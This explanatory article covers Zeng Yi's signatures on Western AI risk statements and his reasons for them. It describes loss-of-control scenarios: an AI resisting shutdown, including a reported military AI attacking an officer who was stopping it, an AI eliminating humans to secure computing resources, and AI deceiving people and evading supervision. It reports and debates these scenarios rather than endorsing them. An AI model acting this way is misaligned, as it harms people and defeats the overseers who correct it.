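# Chinese Academy of Sciences researchers and the Western statements on AI extinction risk and pausing AI

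## Who are the researchers, and what are the three statements?

Between March 2023 and October 2025 two Western non-profit organisations published three short statements on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and invited scientists and others to sign them. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the first two. Both signatures appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), in which an American research institute collected Chinese remarks on AI risk. He had little Chinese company. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) put the first signatories of the second statement at more than 370, and its headline gives the Chinese share. (Chinese usage puts the surname first; English-language lists usually print his name as Yi Zeng.)

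### The Academy and its Institute of Automation

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state research body, so a professor at one of its institutes works for the state. According to its website, the Academy has a staff of 71,300, about 61,700 of them professional researchers, and consists of a network of research institutes, a learned society and a group of universities. The learned society has advised the Chinese government on major questions of science and technology since 1955, according to its own site (CASAD, 2024).

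The Institute of Automation opened in October 1956. According to a company profile on the recruitment site Zhaopin, it pioneered control science in China and took part in "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave the country nuclear weapons and its first satellite. In 1968 the whole institute became part of the space programme, with a military designation, and in 1970 the Academy re-established it as a civilian institute. Its researchers later moved into pattern recognition, the branch of computing in which machines learn to recognise characters, faces or speech. At the end of 2014 the institute had 574 employees, 535 of them scientific staff.

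The Institute of Automation now works mainly on artificial intelligence. Its exhibitor profile, World Robot Conference's *Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences*, gives its mission as "forging a national strategic sci-tech force" in the field. In 2021 a team at the institute launched Zidongtaichu, a model with 100 billion parameters (numbers set during training) that handles text, images and audio. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Scientists @CAS* describes a company that turns the team's work into products.

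### Zeng Yi

Zeng's own research is quite different from work on models of that kind. He directs the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab, which describes its long-term programme as understanding and simulating the brain at several scales and then building AI systems on what researchers learn. Much of the work uses spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons pass on short pulses at particular moments, as nerve cells do, rather than the continuous values used in ordinary networks. The Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in *Chinese Scientists Propose Strategy for Studying Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence* (2023) that his team had proposed a way to evolve the circuits of such a network so that they resemble the brain's more closely. His team also gave several cooperating programs a rough "theory of mind", the ability to model what others are about to do. The English site of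 the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences, lists that project among the institute's research highlights.

Zeng does not train systems like GPT-4, the OpenAI model that prompted the first of the three statements. But he shares the goal of human-level AI, and his laboratory presents brain-inspired intelligence as a route to it.

The other half of his work is ethics and governance. He is the founding director of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which is part of the Institute of Automation, according to the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab's *Yi Zeng*. The best record of his posts at the time of the first two statements is his byline in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, which he published in June 2023, days after the second. It lists the laboratory, the ethics centre and a separate Center for Long-term AI, all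 of which he directed, as well as advisory seats on China's National Governance Committee of New Generation AI and a UNESCO expert group. He had also worked with foreigners before, on a 2020 article, recalled by TechNode, about overcoming barriers between cultures in AI ethics. He later took on larger roles, including founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*.

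### Extinction, superintelligence and control

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that AI systems cause the death of all humans, whether through their own actions or through how people use them. Many authors also use "existential risk", a broader term that includes disasters humanity survives but never recovers from.

Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to the wording on the website for the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The accompanying press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, uses a slightly lower threshold of "most cognitive tasks". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually refers to a system that matches capable people across almost any task without necessarily far outperforming them.

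Loss of control, which links the other two ideas, is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. If a system could plan better than the people in charge of it, and its aims differed from theirs, it might prevent them from switching it off, and what it did afterwards could, in the worst case, kill everyone. The phrase also has a looser political use. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that when the first statement came out, Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, warned of losing control "to a bunch of unelected people in tech companies". That worry is about who runs AI companies, and it would remain even if every system obeyed its operators perfectly.

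Not all researchers accept the chain of reasoning or think it is the right thing to discuss. Vice also quoted Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who called the letter's questions about nonhuman minds replacing people "ridiculous". Emily Bender, a linguist whose work the letter cites, replied that the dangers she had written about were concentrated power and a damaged information ecosystem, not AI that is too powerful. A scientist in Princeton or Beijing may therefore be missing from the lists of signatories because they disagree with the premise.

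### The organisers and the three texts

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. It says it was founded in 2014 and has staff in the United States and Europe. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described his foundation as a major donor.

The Center for AI Safety is a separate non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher. It says it wrote its statement because experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because it wanted them to see how many others shared that concern.

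The statements came out in this order:

- March 2023, the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 30 May 2023, the extinction statement. In a single sentence the Center for AI Safety called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.
- 22 October 2025, the superintelligence statement. The Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

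The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023 but was made public about a week later; *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), from Zeng's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, gives the date as 29 March. The overview of letters on the Future of Life Institute's site lists the superintelligence statement under 22 September 2025, but the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gives the release date as 22 October. The October date is more reliable because the newsletter reproduces a launch post with that date.

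The texts commit their signers to quite different things. The extinction statement does not include a call to stop anything, so the head of an AI company could sign it and keep training larger models. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it, though he had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Signing the pause letter meant supporting an immediate, temporary pause by particular laboratories. The superintelligence statement has no time limit, but it covers a technology that does not yet exist and does not apply to ordinary AI products.

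### How an open list gathers names

All three are open-list statements, meaning that the organiser finishes the text and anyone may then ask to add their name. The signers do not write the text. Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter after consulting a few experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories "only found out about the letter when asked to sign". They could accept the text as written or decline to sign, and some signed with reservations. Emad Mostaque, then head of the company Stability AI, signed but told his followers that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. A signature is therefore good evidence that a person supported the letter's general purpose, but weaker evidence that they would defend every clause.

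People sign through a web form. The page for the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) invites readers to add their signature and gives an address to write to if their name is listed in error. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* has its own form. Whoever fills in the form supplies the name, job and employer, so the accuracy of the list depends on how well the organiser checks the entries. The Future of Life Institute did too little checking in the first days of the pause letter.

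As a result, Vice found, the list at first included false entries for Altman; Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; and Xi Jinping, the president of China. At the start of April, Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, a Korean report that drew on the Guardian, also named Xi and LeCun among people who had never agreed to the letter. In the LessWrong forum thread *FLI open letter*, a reader copied out Xi's entry while it was still visible. It listed a string of foreign decorations and misspelled "People's Republic of China". Few people can have believed it, but a false entry for a little-known professor in Beijing would have been much harder to spot.

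Checking improved within days, though not smoothly. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the Future of Life Institute, told the journalist Brandon Gorrell that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake and that his organisation had removed them and tightened its vetting. Gorrell recounts in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Altman's name then reappeared and the rapper Ja Rule's was added. In an early report for TIME, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, Perrigo (2023) warned that the magazine could not verify every signature. The organisers blamed an early leak, saying that people had shared the letter on social media before its planned release and that some had added names "incorrectly and maliciously". They stopped displaying new signatures while they caught up on checking.

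Afterwards, the Future of Life Institute vouched in its FAQs for the names at the top of the list, but not for the thousands below. The total eventually passed 31,000. For a prominent signer the list itself may be enough. For an obscure one, a careful reader will want something more, such as a remark by the signer or a page from his or her employer. The organisers also kept collecting signatures during the stoppage without showing them to readers, so anyone who searched the list for Chinese names in the last days of March 2023 could have missed a real signer as well as found a false one.

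The signature totals don't show how many signers work in China either. The superintelligence statement's own site at one point showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the overview on the Future of Life Institute's main site has shown 134,015 for the same text.

The Center for AI Safety lists Zeng as professor and laboratory director at the "Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences". Such an affiliation identifies a signatory and shows their standing to speak on the subject, but it does not commit the employer. The same list includes Ted Lieu with his title as a member of the US House of Representatives, though his signature does not commit the House. Perrigo counted at least four Google employees among the signatories of the early pause letter, and their signatures did not make a pause Google's policy.

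Zeng signed on his own behalf. The Institute of Automation would take a position by publishing one in its own name or through its director. Elsewhere in the institute, the Zidongtaichu team was developing a large model.

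## What did the Institute of Automation's researchers sign?

Zeng signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, but whether he signed the superintelligence statement is unconfirmed. No other researcher at the Institute of Automation is known to have signed any of the three.

### The pause letter

In its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute called on "all AI labs", whatever their country, to pause immediately. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and include all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

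The letter's threshold was loose because it gave no measure of power, such as an amount of computing or a test score. In its FAQs of 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute wrote of models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different criterion because a smaller model can outperform a larger one. It added that the call did not extend to all AI research or to systems already on the market. Developers, including the Zidongtaichu team at Zeng's institute, would therefore have had to stop only if they were about to train something more powerful than GPT-4.

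The letter called for a pause of at least six months and contains no rule for ending it. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, so that systems following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Finishing the protocols was not an explicit condition for resuming work. Signers who took an earlier passage seriously had accepted much more than a six-month pause. Under that passage, which has no time limit, developers should build powerful AI systems only once there is good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and the required confidence rises with a system's potential effects.

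The letter also lists requests to policymakers, including new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Its precedents for halting a dangerous technology are human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, eugenics and "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities. The Future of Life Institute published fuller policy recommendations in a separate paper on 12 April. People who had signed the letter in March had not endorsed that paper.

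### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ..." It addresses no one in particular and prescribes no measure or deadline. It also gives no probability and does not explain whether the danger comes from a system beyond human control or from people who misuse one.

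The extinction statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't much narrow down which policies a signer might want. Governments treat nuclear war as a priority and have responded with arms treaties, inspections, deterrence and, in some countries, more weapons. A signer could want a treaty on AI, licences for developers, more safety research or a complete halt.

### The superintelligence statement

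In the third text, the Future of Life Institute's prohibition is "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Read literally, the prohibition must stay in place while either condition is unmet, but the statement does not oblige anyone to lift it once both are met.

Both conditions are vague. The statement does not specify what share of scientists would make a consensus or who would declare one. It also leaves open which countries' publics must agree, which matters because one country could develop superintelligence and every other country would have to live with it. The opinion poll that the organisers released with the statement covered only the United States. Hardin reported that 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

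Supporters disagree about what to call the proposal. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls it a moratorium. Stuart Russell, who signed it, told the organisers that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Opponents have read it as much broader. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, recounts an exchange with Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, who could not see how existing research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Ball also feared the global authority that enforcement might require. Max Tegmark replied that people had been right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

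Ball has a point about enforcement, which the statement doesn't address. Tegmark's reply is still a valid defence of signing, because people can reasonably endorse an aim before they decide how to achieve it. A signature on this text is therefore very weak evidence of which laws or institutions the signer would accept.

### Why one signature does not imply another

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
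|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Make reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| Addressed to | All AI laboratories, with governments as the fallback | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
| Duration | At least six months | No time limit | Until both conditions hold, at the earliest |
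| Conditions | A public, verifiable pause that includes all key developers | None | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control; strong public support |

Some people signed one text and rejected another. thezvi declined to sign the pause letter, which he thought deeply flawed. He later signed the extinction statement because it asked for no particular law or action, and the superintelligence statement because it would leave ordinary AI development alone. Sam Altman criticised the pause letter but signed the extinction statement. Emad Mostaque's name is on both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and the Future of Life Institute counts him among the signers of the superintelligence statement.

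A person could also sign the pause letter without believing that AI might kill everyone, since the letter also covers propaganda and job losses, and the word "extinction" does not appear in its body. Someone else could support a six-month pause to give regulators time to catch up and still want superintelligence eventually. A person who wants superintelligence prohibited may not object to models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4.

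Zeng's two signatures in 2023 show that he supported a temporary halt at a particular threshold and regarded extinction as a risk deserving priority. Neither commits him to a prohibition with no end date, so they cannot substitute for a third signature.

### Zeng's signatures of 2023

The evidence is strongest for the extinction statement. On 31 May 2023, the day after its launch, TechNode named Zeng as a signatory and gave the Institute of Automation as his employer. He was the fifteenth name on the Center for AI Safety's list in October 2024, under the heading "AI Scientists", and was still fifteenth in January 2026. The organisers confirm each signature by email before adding it.

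The evidence that Zeng signed the pause letter is secondhand. A MIRI memo says he signed "a call to pause giant AI experiments" and cites the letter in a footnote. MIRI compiled the memo to show that prominent people in China are willing to cooperate on AI risk, so it had a reason to include every signature it could find, but that alone is no reason to doubt a specific claim with a reference. A better reason for caution is that the letter had false entries in its first days, including Xi Jinping's name, and someone could have added Zeng's the same way. But two months later Zeng signed a statement on the same subject, whose organiser checked email addresses, and a forged entry is unlikely to have matched his views so well.

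Zeng signed another text in October 2023 that readers may confuse with these. It was a dialogue statement, meaning that participants in a closed meeting drafted and signed it. According to Tsinghua AIR, the AI industry research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, more than 20 scientists and governance experts met for three days at Ditchley Park in England, and some of them signed a joint statement. Zeng signed as head of his laboratory and of the ethics centre, both at the Institute of Automation. The signatories called for coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance, and for governments to restrain reckless competition.

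### Is he on the list of 2025?

Several sources on the superintelligence statement do not name Zeng as a signer. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter mentions Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, and Peng Zhang, an AI company executive. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, a Korean report on the launch, names Yao and Zhang Yaqin, also of Tsinghua. The press release includes no Chinese names. Since the organisers were choosing a few dozen well-known people from a list that soon grew to tens of thousands, Zeng's absence is only weak evidence that he did not sign.

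MIRI's memo does not mention Zeng signing the 2025 superintelligence statement, but this is only weak evidence that he did not sign. Such a signature is exactly the sort of evidence MIRI set out to collect, and the memo includes a remark Zeng made on a panel in April 2026 and credits him with only the two 2023 texts. But it also quotes Yao on existential risk without mentioning that he signed the superintelligence statement, even though the Future of Life Institute itself had announced it. MIRI evidently did not check the 2025 list for Chinese names, or chose not to use it.

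*Superintelligence development* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, includes an interview with Zeng. The editor's note begins with the open letter and the support it had received from some scientists, then introduces Zeng as a researcher at the Institute of Automation who would explain why safety should come first, but it does not mention a signature by him. An editor who knew that he had signed would probably have mentioned it, though they might have preferred to leave it out.

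One weak source suggests that Zeng may have signed. An anonymous blog post of 24 October 2025, *Over 1,000 Public Figures Sign Petition* (2025), quotes him as saying that there is no solid scientific evidence or practical method to ensure that superintelligence is safe. The organisers published comments from signers, and the quotation could be one of those, but it could equally come from a journalist who asked him for a reaction. The post names Yao and Zhang Yaqin as Chinese signatories, but not Zeng. It is also careless, omitting public support from the petition's conditions and giving the number of signatures as 3,193 at noon on 23 October, when the Future of Life Institute had already announced more than 15,000 the day before.

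The question therefore stays open until someone finds an entry in the full list with Zeng's name and one of his positions. The entry might not mention the Institute of Automation, because by 2025 he was also dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the blog post quotes him under a garbled version of that title. For now, it is accurate to say that he signed the two texts of 2023 and later spoke publicly about the dangers that the third was meant to address.

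### Other researchers at the institute

Zeng's is the only entry on the Center for AI Safety's October 2024 list that gives the Institute of Automation as an affiliation, and no other institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences appears. This is fairly good evidence that none of his colleagues signed, but the list ended in a button for showing more names, so it may have been incomplete. Some entries also give a job without an employer, such as "Associate Professor", so a search by institution could miss a colleague.

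Much less is certain about the pause letter, which has 31,810 signatures. *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, a news report reposted by Communications Today, confirms that a group of AI experts from mainland China and Hong Kong supported it. In April 2023, Zeng's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance wrote that some Chinese professionals had signed, but gave no names. The statement appears in a survey of Chinese opinion on the letter that Zeng wrote with three colleagues, two of whom, Lu Enmeng and Zhao Feifei, worked at the Institute of Automation. Their work on the survey shows that people at the institute were studying the proposal, but because the survey reported other people's views, it is not evidence that either of them signed the letter.

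The superintelligence statement also has no confirmed signer from the institute. Andrew Yao signed it, but he runs an institute at Tsinghua, as Tsinghua AIR's list of the Ditchley Park signatories shows, and not at the Institute of Automation. The blog post introduces him as an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which means he is an elected member of the Academy's learned society. Academicians may work anywhere.

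### The conflicting dates

The pause letter has two dates, 22 and 29 March 2023, which are probably when the text was finished and when it was published. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the date he signed. The organisers most likely spent the week in between collecting the first signatures privately, which fits their complaint about an early leak.

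Anyone who signed before 29 March had probably received a personal invitation, while a later signer could have read about the letter in the news and filled in the form unprompted. There is no public record of the day Zeng signed, so it is impossible to tell whether the Future of Life Institute approached him or he came forward himself.

The organisers' press release for the superintelligence statement, which begins with the word "Today", is now dated 27 March 2026, a third date besides those in September and October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) supports the October date. It went online on 22 October at 4:01 UTC, one minute past midnight in New York, which suggests that journalists had the text in advance and were waiting for an agreed hour. The March 2026 date cannot be right, because the press had covered the launch five months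 earlier, and it probably reflects a later change to the web page.

The September date is harder to explain. It may be wrong by a month, or it may be when the text was finished, as 22 March seems to be for the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute has not explained the discrepancy. For finding Chinese press reports of the launch, 22 October is the better starting date.

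## Why did Zeng Yi sign?

Zeng signed the pause letter because he thought companies were deploying large AI models before anyone had prepared for the harm they could do. He signed the extinction statement because he believes that people could cause a catastrophe by misusing today's systems or trusting them too much, and that a future superintelligence would have no reason to spare humanity.

Zeng Yi, head of the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab, was worried about AI before either statement was written. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he told the Future of Life Institute that the pandemic had exposed a lack of long-term research and planning for catastrophic risks, and that the same lesson applied to AGI and superintelligence. He did not know when such systems would arrive, but he expected potentially catastrophic risks however developers built them. The institute therefore knew his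 views before it began collecting signatures in 2023, which makes a personal invitation to sign more plausible but doesn't prove there was one.

### The pause letter: time to prepare

Zeng explained his first signature in an interview with Wenhui Daily, a Shanghai newspaper, on 12 May 2023. Shen (2023) introduced him in *对话曾毅* ("Conversation with Zeng Yi") as a signatory of the pause letter and asked why he thought the pause was necessary. He answered without disputing that he had signed, so the signature is almost certainly genuine.

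Zeng worried most that generative models, which produce text, images or sound, were developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He said that companies were all building large models, but few explained how they would guard against the dangers. He thought they were experimenting too early and too aggressively.

Zeng said a six-month pause was too short to think through the risks and guard against them, but worth trying and much better than making no preparations.

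Most of the dangers he described to Shen were social. Fabricated content was making it hard for people to believe what they saw and heard, and organisations were giving AI tools responsibilities that only a person can bear. He considered AI as important a problem as climate change, and possibly more urgent. He still wanted people to use AI, and complained that developers concentrated on education and health, where the profits were clearer, and did almost nothing for biodiversity or the climate.

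Zeng did not mention extinction or superintelligence in the interview, even when Shen asked whether humans could always keep AI as a tool. His answers therefore explain his support for a pause but reveal little about why he signed the extinction statement, which came out 18 days later.

### The extinction statement: dangers now and later

Zeng wrote about catastrophic risk in Global Times that June and spoke the following month at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. He told the Council that he was giving his personal view. According to the record of its *9381st meeting* (2023), he warned that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction.

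Zeng's near-term reason was that people have not found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. Such a system, he said, would not even know what humans, life and death are. His long-term reason was that nobody has given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and finding a solution may take decades.

Much of the briefing dealt with military and diplomatic uses. Zeng wanted humans to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons and effective control over every weapon that uses AI. He said a supervisor with too much information to absorb does not have effective control. He also opposed automated negotiations between countries because AI might amplify deception and distrust. He proposed that the Council consider a working group of experts on AI, peace and security.

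The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023) is Zeng's own text of the briefing. It differs slightly from the UN record, which mentions only extinction, while Zeng's text also warns of AI "replacing" humankind. MIRI's memo quotes Zeng's text, so readers may come across both versions.

In September he told TIME (2023) that countries had no real choice but to work together on the risks.

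### Ants, tools and enemies

In March 2024 Zeng gave two interviews about what advanced AI might become. He told CGTN (2024), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, that AI could be a tool, a quasi-member of society or an enemy. He told Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, that AGI or superintelligence might be so much more intelligent than humans that it would see them as humans see ants. MIRI quotes the passage about ants.

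People rarely hate ants, but they build roads over ants' nests. The comparison suggests that a superintelligence could be dangerous simply because it did not care about people. Zeng added that "many people" expect it to compete with humans for resources and even endanger their survival. He was reporting a common fear and did not say in this passage how likely he thought it was.

He used ants again in a lecture at Peking University in November 2025, this time to criticise humans. According to the Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, he said a generative model asked about ants typically lists uses for them, such as medicine, jam or animal feed. He thought such answers reflected a human habit of ranking other species by usefulness. He then asked whether people who fear a superintelligence had ever thought of protecting ants. He had made a similar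 point at the Security Council, where he said people might need to change how they treat one another and other species.

Zeng's lecture slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, undated but from 2024 or later, combine the two sides of his thinking. He asks what to do about machine intelligence that "Seems to be Intelligent but actually not, and may be Very Risky". For the longer term, he warns that AI that can evolve by itself might learn to exploit human limitations, change its own goals, or deceive and destroy people without their noticing.

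Zeng's public explanations are more credible because he has given broadly the same ones to Chinese readers, diplomats and students, and because his concern about superintelligence predates the statements. Still, Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, cautions that experts in China generally avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines, though they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled its view.

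### How can a machine without understanding threaten humanity?

Zeng thinks current models do not understand anything. In a feature printed beside the Wenhui interview, he said that a large model has no concept of "I", so it cannot tell itself from others or put itself in someone else's place. If a user writes that she is unhappy and the model generates a question about how to cheer her up, in his view it has only linked one piece of text to another.

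Shen reported in the feature that many technologists saw ChatGPT as a "high-tech parrot" and therefore did not think the situation was critical. Zeng also believes that the models are unintelligent, but he can still sign warnings about them because he has two separate arguments, one about people's use of today's tools and one about a future system with aims of its own.

The argument about today's tools is that a model without understanding can still produce convincing text and plausible advice. Some people will use it to deceive others, and some will trust it with decisions it is unfit to make. If those decisions concern weapons or relations between nuclear powers, a mistake could kill enormous numbers of people.

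The first two steps are sound, since fraud and misplaced trust don't depend on what goes on inside the machine. But Zeng puts too much weight on understanding, and his point about responsibility is stronger. People rely on autopilots that understand nothing, because engineers have tested them within known limits. A language model is unfit to decide on a missile launch mainly because nobody can guarantee how it will behave, and because it can't be held responsible for the result.

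The last step in Zeng's argument, from catastrophe to extinction, is the weakest. He told the Security Council that near-term AI could cause extinction, but he did not describe how manipulation or bad advice would kill everyone. Nuclear war is the most plausible route in the briefing, but it might leave survivors.

His own academic work defines existential risk more narrowly. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues call a risk existential only if the share of humanity affected, the severity of the harm and the time needed to recover are all extreme. They consider only risks that AI causes directly, through malicious use or a system's own failure. They exclude, for example, the case of a man who mistakes an AI's neutral analysis for approval and then destroys humanity. They accept that this could happen and leave it out to keep the paper focused,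 but it involves the same misplaced trust that Zeng warns about.

Zeng gave a more direct example at Peking University, where he said that an AI told to complete a computation no matter what might eliminate humans to get all the computing resources. He said this was more than a hypothesis, and that he knew of a military AI that had tried to attack an officer who was stopping it. The Yenching Academy account gives no country, date or document for this incident, so it can't count as evidence.

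The computing example is still useful because the AI in it doesn't need a self or ill will, only an instruction, skill at planning and access to the means to carry it out. This partly explains how AI could go from current models to causing extinction. But it also blurs Zeng's distinction between today's unthinking tools and later self-directed systems, because a system could escape human control without ever becoming the kind of mind he describes.

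The longer-term argument is that developers will eventually build a system that can change itself and its goals. It would become far more capable than people and have no reason to protect them. Finding such a reason may take decades, so the search has to begin while AI is still weak.

It is uncertain whether anyone will build such a system, but Zeng's laboratory is doing related work. The slide on the dangers of self-evolving AI also shows his team's evolved neural circuits, labeled as near-term progress. By contrast, Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has said that machines don't need self-awareness because their intelligence need not resemble human intelligence, according to Logogram.

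The claim that a superintelligence would have no reason to protect people rests partly on the comparison with ants, but ants did not design humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison when he wrote that humanity's fate could come to depend on machines as the gorillas' fate depends on humans. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reply that gorillas have no effective way to shape human behaviour, but humans still have a chance to shape the machines. The animal comparisons therefore describe what could happen if people fail to do this, but not how likely failure is.

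Timing is the strongest part of the argument. In their red-lines paper, Zeng and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which the most common forecast for AGI was around 2050, and warn that it could come sooner. If the safety problem takes decades to solve, 2023 was not too early to start working on it. A scientist who thought GPT-4 was unintelligent could therefore still want to delay its successors.

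### Empathy of its own

Zeng also proposes making superintelligence safe by having AI develop its own empathy and moral intuition. It would then avoid harming people because it understood what harm is.

Developers usually try to make a model behave well through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate its answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In the co-alignment paper, Zeng and colleagues object that people cannot give useful ratings to a system much more intelligent than they are, and that the system learns which answers people approve of without understanding why.

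They use the ideas of the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) to explain the second objection. Wang taught that the mind is in itself neither good nor evil, that good and evil appear once it forms intentions, and that conscience is the ability to tell them apart. In Zeng's version, an untrained AI is neither good nor evil, and training on human data gives it both. Human feedback is supposed to teach it the difference. But knowing the difference requires understanding, which requires thinking, and in his view only something with a self can think.

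Zeng therefore wants to start with the self. His slides set out a path from self-perception to distinguishing self from others, then to empathy, altruism and moral intuition, and finally to moral decisions. His team has built small models of some of these abilities. One reproduces the rubber hand illusion, in which a person comes to feel that a fake hand is their own. In others, a robot recognises itself in a mirror or a spiking neural network simulates pain. He calls the altruistic behaviour achieved so far "very initial". Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) continue this work with theory of mind and a form of self-imagination in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*.

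The model for all this is the evolution of morality in mammals. Zeng and his co-authors follow an account in which morality began with care for offspring and gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has a comparable idea, as the title of TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* indicates.

External rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw, and they fail if the system finds a way round them. If the theory is right, a system with real empathy would hold back from a harmful act that no rule mentions. But people could no longer count on obedience, because a machine that makes its own moral judgements may refuse an instruction.

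Zeng accepts much of this. He thinks humans and advanced AI should shape their shared values together, and that people will have to change too. On one slide he writes that aligning humans with the future is even harder than aligning AI with human values. This view is quite different from the superintelligence statement, which makes control a requirement.

He would still keep rules. The red-lines paper distinguishes constructive thinking, which is based on trust that humans and AI can live in harmony, from preventive thinking, which is based on distrust and means setting limits in advance. Zeng and his colleagues want both, with external prohibitions as a backup in case a machine's inner morality fails.

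### Would a machine with a self be kind?

Having a self does not make anyone benevolent. Some humans are cruel even though they have selves and a capacity for empathy. A self might also give a machine interests of its own, including an interest in preventing people from switching it off. Mammals evolved to care for one another in groups whose members depended on each other, but a superintelligence might not need humans.

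Zeng proposes something close to machine consciousness as a remedy, but other Chinese researchers have treated machine consciousness as a danger. In a 2021 paper, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, and six co-authors listed the "uncontrollability of consciousness" among the sources of risk from AGI, according to Logogram. Logogram's author finds their use of the word "consciousness" inconsistent.

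Zeng concedes part of the objection. The theory of mind that helps a nurse comfort a patient also helps a swindler. Zeng and colleagues write in the co-alignment paper that an AI could use this ability to deceive people and evade supervision, and they cite evidence that language models can already induce false beliefs in others. In the interview China Daily published in 2026, he asked what would happen if superintelligence turned out "super-malevolent" instead of "super-altruistic".

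In reply, he proposes combining empathy with firm constraints and real-time human oversight, leaving the final decision to humans. This is sensible for systems that people can still check. The original difficulty returns with superintelligence because, according to the same paper, direct human supervision will not be feasible once AI far exceeds human abilities. The authors hope that automated tools will find and explain a system's hidden values, but nobody can test such tools on a superintelligence before one exists.

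Even a well-meaning superintelligence might get things wrong, because empathy alone would not tell it what a good future for humans looks like. Conitzer reverses the ant comparison by imagining how ants might have made humans care about them. In one of his fictional memoirs, a human building a bridge for his colony hears a cry, runs off and spears an anteater, more concerned with killing it than with his own safety. Conitzer finds no version of such devotion that would completely satisfy the ants.

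Zeng does not claim to have solved the problem, and MIRI reports that he said so on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026. His case for slowing down does not depend on his own research succeeding. The reason for delay he gave Wenhui Daily in 2023 was that people have not prepared, and that reason becomes stronger if machines cannot develop a morality of their own.

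## How many other Chinese scientists signed?

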